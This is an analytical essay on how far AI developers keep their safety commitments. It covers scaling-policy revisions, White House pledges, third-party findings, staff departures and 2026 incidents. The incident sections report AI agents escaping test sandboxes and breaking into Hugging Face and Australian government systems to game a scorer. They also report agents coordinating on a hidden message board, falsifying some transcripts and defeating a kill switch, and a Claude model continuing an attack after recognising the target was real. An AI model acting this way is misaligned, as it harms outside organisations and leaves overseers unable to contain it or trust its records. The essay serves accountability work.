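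In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to it. That argument may be right, but the company met a standard it had just made easier to meet. A record that shows only "ASL-3 activated" would omit that change.

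Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced the general pause commitment and introduced two sets of safeguards. Anthropic said it would pursue the first set whatever its rivals did. The second was more ambitious and meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

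In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protections match theirs.

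Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless rival. The second is especially unlikely to take effect because it requires all the relevant competitors to be careful. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, but developers reveal little about their internal safeguards.

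Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July, version 3.4 reduced the group of employees guaranteed access to unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Version 3.4 also says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its specific commitments do not cover, but outsiders could never show that the company had failed to consider it.

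| Anthropic's promise | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models at least every three months (2023) | One round finished three days late, by its own account | Late |
| Have ASL-3 protections in place before releasing an ASL-3 model (2023) | Activated them in May 2025, after narrowing the security standard | Kept, with a note on the change |
| Define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model (2023) | Dropped the promise in March 2025 | Changed, probably before it fell due |
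| Manage finances to allow for a pause (2023) | The evidence is inside the company | Impossible to check |
| Pause if protections fall behind (2023) | Replaced the promise in February 2026 | Changed before it fell due |

The last score depends on Anthropic's own judgement that no model's capabilities had exceeded its protections. The timing invites suspicion, because on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the policy was rewritten, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had contained the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so it did not use the uncertainty to avoid that work.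 Still, Anthropic alone decided whether its most demanding promise applied, and most pause commitments likewise leave that decision to the developer.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, allowed it to release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop further only those at "high" or lower. The second version, in April 2025, set thresholds for a model's capabilities instead. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it judged the risks "sufficiently minimized", and to apply safeguards to a model with "Critical" capability even during development.

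The April 2025 version also added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The promise of public acknowledgement is the most useful to outsiders, because they could score it as broken if evidence emerged that OpenAI had relaxed a requirement for this reason without announcing it.

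Google DeepMind's commitment allowed alternatives to a pause from the start. In May 2024 the company wrote that if a model approached a dangerous capability before protections were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or take other protective steps. By February 2025 it had also warned in its framework that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

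In its February 2025 framework, Meta made a more direct promise to "stop development" if a model reached the critical level of risk and Meta could not reduce that risk. Meta defined a critical model as one that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so the promise covered only an extreme case.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if protections fall behind (September 2023) | Promises a delay only if it has a clear lead or its close rivals all have strong protections (February 2026) |
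| OpenAI | Stop developing models whose risk stays above "high" (December 2023) | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Hold deployment or development, or take other steps (May 2024) | Adoption may depend on what other developers do (February 2025) |
| Meta | Stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk (February 2025) | Weakened or dropped by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's panel |

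In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting development in all four companies' frameworks. By then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards depend on what rivals did, a change that nobody could have detected just by counting the frameworks with a pause clause.

Meta's case shows a similar problem with overall grades. The institute's July panel credited the company with a more detailed framework even though its pause commitment had weakened. A grade that combines how detailed a framework is with how firmly it binds the developer can rise while the developer promises less.

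### Were the developers moving the goalposts?

According to Axios, the institute's reviewers said the changes at the four companies were "moving the goalposts" and had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments.

The developers' main defence is that a pause by one company achieves little if the others continue. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators acted. In its new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers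 stop, careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but slower laboratory studies were inconclusive. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the protections it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. On this last point, it cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

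These are serious reasons for changing the policy, but most of them were foreseeable. Anthropic writes that it recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it had hoped governments would be cooperating by then. It still made a commitment with no exception for ordinary competition. A promise to pause is worth having precisely when rivals carry on. A promise to pause only if the developer would not fall behind is much weaker than the one Anthropic appeared to make in 2023.

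The charge of moving the goalposts is therefore fair when applied to the companies' promises, but weaker when applied to their conduct. None of the four companies has said that it carried on after a model crossed a threshold requiring a pause. A company can also show restraint that it never promised. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release on safety grounds after weakening its framework. But outsiders have lost the ability to predict such decisions and to hold a company to account when it decides otherwise.

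California's Senate Bill 53 could restore some of that ability, because it makes published frameworks binding on large developers. But Anthropic meets the law's requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the state may not be able to enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy, and outsiders need to track both. The law may also encourage companies to write vaguer promises, since precise ones are easier to enforce.

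### Should an announced retreat count for less than a silent one?

Anthropic announced its retreat, published the new text and explained its reasons. The company wrote that it could instead have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, which would have left the pause commitment formally intact but almost worthless. Most outsiders would probably not have noticed that change.

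Weakening a promise openly is better than doing it secretly, because employees, customers and legislators learn that a protection is gone and can respond. Critics also have a practical reason to treat an open change more leniently. If they punish announced and hidden changes equally, a developer that wants to weaken a promise is better off hiding the change, which may never be discovered.

But when a developer drops a promise to stop, explaining why in advance doesn't protect the public if a dangerous model appears. It also does little for people who relied on the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. In the 2023 version, that warning covered only an extreme emergency. The post also conceded that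 it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. He said they had contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not advancing AI capabilities and had told him to hold Anthropic to it. This is one person's account of private conversations. If it is accurate, Anthropic's staff made the promise sound firmer than its text, and some people will have decided whether to trust or join the company on that basis.

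The fairest solution is to record protection and openness separately. An announced retreat should count the same as a silent one for protection, because it weakens the developer's promise by the same amount. For openness, the developer should get credit for announcing the change, and more credit if the notice came early, explained the change clearly and showed the old wording beside the new. Anthropic's version 3.0 deserves most of that credit.

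Anthropic deserves less credit for how it handled version 2.1. It disclosed in the policy's changelog that it had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests in advance. But the summary on its updates page described the changes as minor and did not mention the dropped promise, so a reader who relied on the summary would have missed it.

An announced retreat should also affect how much outsiders trust the developer's next promise. Anthropic kept its pause commitment in its written policy for over two years and withdrew it before it had visibly stopped the company from releasing a model. It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic's promises are a fair guide to its conduct when keeping them is moderately burdensome, as it was with ASL-3, and a poor guide when the burden is very high. Nobody has seen the other three companies honour a pause commitment that required a large sacrifice either.

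### Did companies keep their 2023 White House commitments?

Following one promise through nine documents gives depth but leaves out other promises. Wang and colleagues instead scored sixteen companies on all eight commitments the companies had made to the White House. The commitments covered testing, information sharing, model weight security, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and the use of AI for major social problems.

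The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording. They searched what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with sufficient evidence. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time. The companies satisfied about 53% of the indicators, and two people answering yes at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. They attributed many of their disagreements to vague wording in the commitments, which is a good reason to define in advance what counts as keeping a promise.

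OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Meta and Amazon each scored 66.7%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. Companies in the first group of signatories averaged 69.0% and those in the second 44.6%, though Inflection, an early signatory, scored only 36.7%. xAI had not signed, so it has no score. Outsiders should not count a lack of broken promises in a developer's favour if it made no promises.

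The weakest area was the security of model weights. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero, and no company satisfied all three indicators. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%. With eleven zeros and no full marks, the average cannot exceed 20.8%, so 17% must be the right figure.) Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, so useful disclosure is possible.

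By contrast, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of risk the commitments listed. This pattern suggests that companies most reliably keep promises to do what they would have done anyway. The study can't confirm this, because it measures only whether each company's conduct matched its promise at the end of 2024. Without a record of what the companies were doing before they signed, it can't show whether the promises changed their conduct.

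Some of the scores are also too low, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence and a company could have kept them in private. Others are too high. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, in many cases because they made no models that produced either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, so a high score means that a company did something about most of its promises, not that it did enough.

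### Do developers act on adverse findings?

Safety frameworks contain a broader implied promise that the developer will deal with any serious hazard someone finds. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a paper from Harvard University's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examined whether developers visibly do this.

Casper's team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and independent evaluators published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The team classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. 179 of the adverse findings met the team's criteria for significant risk.

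For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases (86.0%). They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

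The 86% may include serious hazards that outsiders found and developers then addressed. A developer may fix a problem without announcing it, because describing the fix could help attackers or because an announcement would draw attention to the flaw. It may also announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. The study counts both cases as no response.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *f* be the share of findings that developers properly addressed, and *d* the share of those fixes that they publicly documented and credited. The study observed the product of the two:

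*f* × *d* = 25/179 ≈ 14%

If developers documented and credited half of their fixes, they addressed 28% of the findings. If they did so for one fix in five, they addressed 70%, and if they did so for only 14% of fixes, they addressed every finding. The study therefore gives only a minimum for how often developers responded.

The lowest estimates are a little less likely because developers had only a few months to respond to the most recent findings. The last reports date from August 2026, and the study came out in November. But a documented response isn't always effective; for example, a company can announce a new filter that attackers soon get around.

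The study is much stronger evidence about openness. Whatever developers did in private, they gave the public a specific, credited account in only one of seven cases. Other industries would not accept this for serious hazards. Casper's team compared AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for response, repair and follow-up checks would make developers act more consistently.

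The 86.0% figure combines the findings about every developer, so it cannot show whether any one of them is a laggard. Someone tracking a single company can apply the same method on a smaller scale by recording each adverse finding about its models, with the date and the exact test, and asking the company what it has done. Ninety days, a common deadline for fixing software flaws, would be reasonable here. The evaluator, if willing, can then rerun the same test on the updated model and on its successor. If the hazard is still there, the company's explanation matters much less. A better result would reveal some of the unannounced fixes that a search of public documents misses, but it would not prove that the company acted because of the finding.

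## Reading incidents, disclosures and staff departures

An evaluator's adverse finding usually concerns harm that could happen. In 2026 some of that harm did happen, when AI models that developers were testing or training got into other organisations' computer systems. Ranking developers by their number of incidents could mislead, because the number depends on how hard each developer looked as well as on how its models behaved.

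Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how much the number of incidents a developer finds can depend on how many runs it checks. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. If Anthropic had checked a random 1% of the runs, its chance of catching any of the six would have been 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, and it would probably have reported a clean record even though the same break-ins had happened. A random 10% sample would still have had about a 53% chance of missing all six.

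A developer also decides whether to publish what it finds. One that has five incidents and finds and publishes them all will appear to have twice as many as one that has twenty, finds a quarter of them and publishes half of those.

### Measures that punish looking less

Outsiders can learn more from how a developer handled each incident. They can count the days from the event to its detection, from detection to telling those affected, and from detection to publication. They can also record who found the incident, whether anyone independent could investigate it, and whether the same failure happened again.

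These measures have weaknesses too. The developer usually supplies the date of detection and can pick a late one, such as the day it finished confirming what had happened. A stricter choice is the first day any employee saw the behaviour. Measuring the delay before detection also still puts a developer that searches its old records at some disadvantage, because it will find old incidents with long delays that it would not have had to report if it had never searched. The fairest comparison uses only events that happened after the developer began routine monitoring.

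A failure has recurred only if it happened again after the developer tried to fix it. An incident that happened before that attempt but was disclosed afterward is not a recurrence.

### OpenAI's incidents

The most serious case occurred while OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

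Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents on 19 July. They connected the agents to the attack on 20 July, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

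That is nine days from the start of the attack to detection. By the stricter definition, though, OpenAI had detected the problem before the attack began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board, and they restarted the tests after rebuilding the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

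Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the breach as a failure to act on several warnings. About six weeks before the attack, someone at OpenAI had made the crucial observation, but it never reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

In an earlier case that came out later, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access on 18 June to non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event (83 if both dates are in Australian time). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government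 health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

Some of the delay occurred within government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents tabled in parliament, which show that OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency that runs Medicare did not start work on the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

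On 29 September, OpenAI found that another agent had taken unpublished fire statistics from the parks service of New South Wales, probably also in June. This time it told the authorities two days later. It went public the day after that, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). That review may well uncover more old incidents, and a raw count of incidents would then make OpenAI look worse for having done the review.

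### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic started on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest events dated from April. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, so the public might never have heard of these incidents without the search.

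Anthropic mainly blames an operational failure. It had told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, it did. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude did not have to break out of anything. This defence is reasonable for much of what happened but weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and carried on. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. A newer internal model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

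Much less is known about Google's case, which came from a test in May. Google confirmed it in September, after a press report. That is weaker evidence of openness than reporting it first would have been, and it does not establish when Google found out. Meta's entries below are all unknown, which should not count for or against the company.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to telling those affected | Detection to publication |
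|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day at most | 1 day |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days | 43 days |
| OpenAI, New South Wales parks service | 3 to 4 months | 2 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days for two, unknown for the third | 6 days |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

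| Case | Who found it | Could outsiders investigate? | Did the failure happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face, before OpenAI traced the source | Yes, on OpenAI's terms | Yes, another escape in September |
| OpenAI, both Australian cases | OpenAI, in a later review | Australian agencies, on their own systems | Two cases close together, before any fix |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Anthropic, in a later review | METR review planned | Three cases before anyone noticed |
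| Google | Unknown, but a press report preceded confirmation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic was no quicker than OpenAI to notice what its models had done, but it told the victims much sooner than OpenAI did in the Medicare case. OpenAI then cut its delay from 30 days to two. That is the clearest improvement in the table, but it is only one case, and it came days after a prime minister had complained in public.

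The September escape is more troubling than the Australian cases because it came after OpenAI had announced its fixes. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it led OpenAI to pause training for the second time in three months. Digital Trends' *OpenAI reveals another Australian government data breach caused by its AI agent* mentions aggressive tactics against a United Nations website and a failed attempt to get into Canada's national archives. Nobody has proved that OpenAI's agents were behind the Canadian attempt, so a tracker should list it separately.

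### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. METR took no payment for the work.

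About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution.

The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had first written that the agents were after the test's solutions. The difference matters for prevention because better protection of the solutions would not have removed the agents' main motive.

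The investigators also found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The experiments were small, and agents that discussed tampering were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. Such falsification is a serious problem for anyone who relies on transcripts to work out what a model did.

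The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of that model. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's response was adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. As the work went on, OpenAI gave them more access than the two days on site originally planned, inviting them back twice and providing over a thousand more transcripts.

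According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's requirements for a thorough investigation include complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved and a way to search the training data. OpenAI provided interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but the investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

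In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have. The investigators of Korean Air's crash in Guam, for example, did not need the airline's permission to set their questions. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of redacting "many important details" and called its decision to continue testing reckless, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Both complaints have some force.

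### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI took the research model out of use, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. As a more lasting change, it now requires automatic checks of the model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes a centralised process for responding to incidents, which addresses the failure to pass on the warning in May.

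OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from that breach. A much better test is how quickly they catch a different kind of misbehaviour, and the results so far are mixed. In July OpenAI restarted its tests within days of a security incident, but in September it noticed the new escape and stopped training. It seems more willing to stop than it was, although its containment had failed again.

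### What departing staff know

David Robinson was in a good position to judge OpenAI's safety work. He worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), he argued that OpenAI fixes problems only as they emerge and that this makes failures inevitable. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

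In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. This claim is unusually easy to check, because OpenAI could weaken it by naming a few such people. Instead, Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". Agreement from a current employee is stronger evidence than agreement from another former one. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended OpenAI's practice of releasing models early and learning from the results, which Robinson had criticised.

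Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September was better known, but outsiders can learn less from it about his employer. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported his warning that the leading developers, including OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. His warning was about the whole industry, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, and he may well not have meant to suggest that it is.

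### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI did not say what the information was.

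Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

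Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. All three posted freely about AI safety while OpenAI employed them. In September, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Their weeks of open criticism support OpenAI's denial that it punished them for speaking out. But a company might tolerate gloomy posts and still object to an employee giving awkward facts to an outside evaluator. OpenAI could help settle this by giving its reasons in writing, and METR could help by saying whether it received anything it should not have.

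Whichever account is true, the dismissals give employees who work with outside evaluators reason to be careful. Wang argued that the remaining staff would read the firings as a warning, and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use them as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI later agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, which partly addresses these concerns, but those evaluators will also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them.

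### How much weight insiders deserve

Counts of staff who leave and publicly criticize their employer mislead for much the same reason as counts of incidents. A developer with a large safety team whose members feel free to speak will produce more public critics than one with hardly any safety staff. If a team has 100 members and each has a 2% chance of leaving in public protest in a given year, even at a well-run company, the chance of at least one such departure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

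Departures are harder to dismiss when many people leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that only 16 of about 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He described those who left as individually giving up, though he could not speak for all of their motives. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, complained when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Robinson made broadly similar complaints two years apart, so a single personal quarrel is an unlikely explanation.

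People who leave are still a biased sample. They are probably unhappier than their colleagues, they may be angry about how the company treated them, and some join a competitor, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic. Their claims may be true, but these biases are a reason to rely more on what they saw at work than on their predictions, and to give more weight to people who lost something by speaking. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Kokotajlo gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI.

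Employees who stay are also a biased sample. Some approve of what the company does, while others fear for their jobs or think they can achieve more from inside. Robinson said he should have stayed and fought, but he thought change from within was almost impossible at the company's pace. Silence from employees is therefore weak evidence that all is well, and even weaker where colleagues have recently lost their jobs after working with outsiders.

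### Why OpenAI's record points both ways

By December 2026, OpenAI's models had the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%. But the company had also been responsible for the most serious known escape of the year, and some of its best-informed former employees thought its approach to safety was badly inadequate.

Timing may be part of the explanation. OpenAI's agents got into the Medicare portal in June and Hugging Face in July, and the latest escape was in September. Gray Swan's results, published in December, are for newer models. In between, OpenAI had trained its models against the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that training probably had some effect.

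The conditions were also very different. In tests after the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Gray Swan measures something else and may not use a similar set-up, so the same reduction may not apply to its results. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Gioino and other reporters that the tests developers publish may not represent how they use their models internally, where safeguards are sometimes off.

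A low rate of cheating per run can also leave a large risk when a developer runs many agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents before the July attack. If 0.8% of 10,000 agents cheat, that is 80 agents, and one of them may leave a message that draws in others. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack took off, more than 90% soon joined in. A test that runs each agent alone cannot measure how cheating spreads between agents.

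Robinson's criticism is about the organisation, so it cannot be rebutted with any model's score. A well-trained model would not have helped the team that saw the warning signs in May to reach someone with the power to stop the tests. Embedded evaluators could at least check whether OpenAI's internal models also have low cheating rates. They could run the same tests on those models under the conditions in which OpenAI uses them, and publish the results.

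## Two records compared: Meta and xAI, 2024 to 2026

Meta rose and xAI fell in the Future of Life Institute's ranking between December 2025 and July 2026, partly because of which company had answered a survey. A file of dated entries on each company allows a better comparison. Each entry also lists the layer of the safety record it belongs to and its status, such as undisputed or only alleged.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Meta and xAI each promised to publish a safety framework.

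### Meta's file

| Date | Entry | Layer | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | F in the first AI Safety Index | All four | Panel's judgement |
| February 2025 | First safety framework | Promises | Undisputed |
| August 2025 | Press report that an internal policy let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children | Internal practice | Meta called the examples erroneous and removed them |
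| By July 2026 | Fuller framework, with a weaker pause commitment | Promises | Panel's reading of the published text |
| By July 2026 | More testing, and a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks | Internal practice | Mostly Meta's own documents |
| August 2026 | Proposed $17 billion settlement over children's safety | Harm | Meta denies the allegations |
| September 2026 | Judge leaves in place an order against a former executive | Internal practice | Undisputed |
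| September 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg attributes a model's delay to safety and security | Internal practice | Meta's claim only |

Meta published its first framework in time for the Paris summit, as it had promised in Seoul. That version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. By July 2026 Meta had added provisions on loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot stop it. The Future of Life Institute also credited the company with more detail on threat modelling, which means working out the steps someone could take to cause a particular harm and which of them a model would make easier. Developers can use good threat modelling to decide what to test. If the hardest part of making a weapon is the laboratory work, for instance, a quiz on textbook biology will miss most of the risk.

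The panel counted the loss-of-control provisions among the industry's constructive attempts at existential safety, but judged those attempts as a group "entirely inadequate". It also advised Meta to make its thresholds measurable and to set up audits of the framework. A measurable threshold, such as a score above 60% on a fixed test, would leave much less room to dispute whether a model had crossed it. Under Meta's 2025 wording, people could argue at length about whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, especially if a rival's model could do the same.

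A more detailed framework is also weak evidence about Meta in particular. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. xAI still fell three places in the ranking, so a fuller framework can't explain the difference between the two companies.

### How much of Meta's rise is practice?

The institute's grades show that testing can account for only part of the rise in Meta's overall score. The score rose by 0.22 even though Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, which lowered the score by at least 0.05. Its gains in the other domains must therefore add up to at least 0.27. Meta's risk assessment grade, which the panel bases on tests a company has actually run and not on stated commitments, rose from D to D+. That can have added at most 0.7 ÷ 6, or about 0.12.

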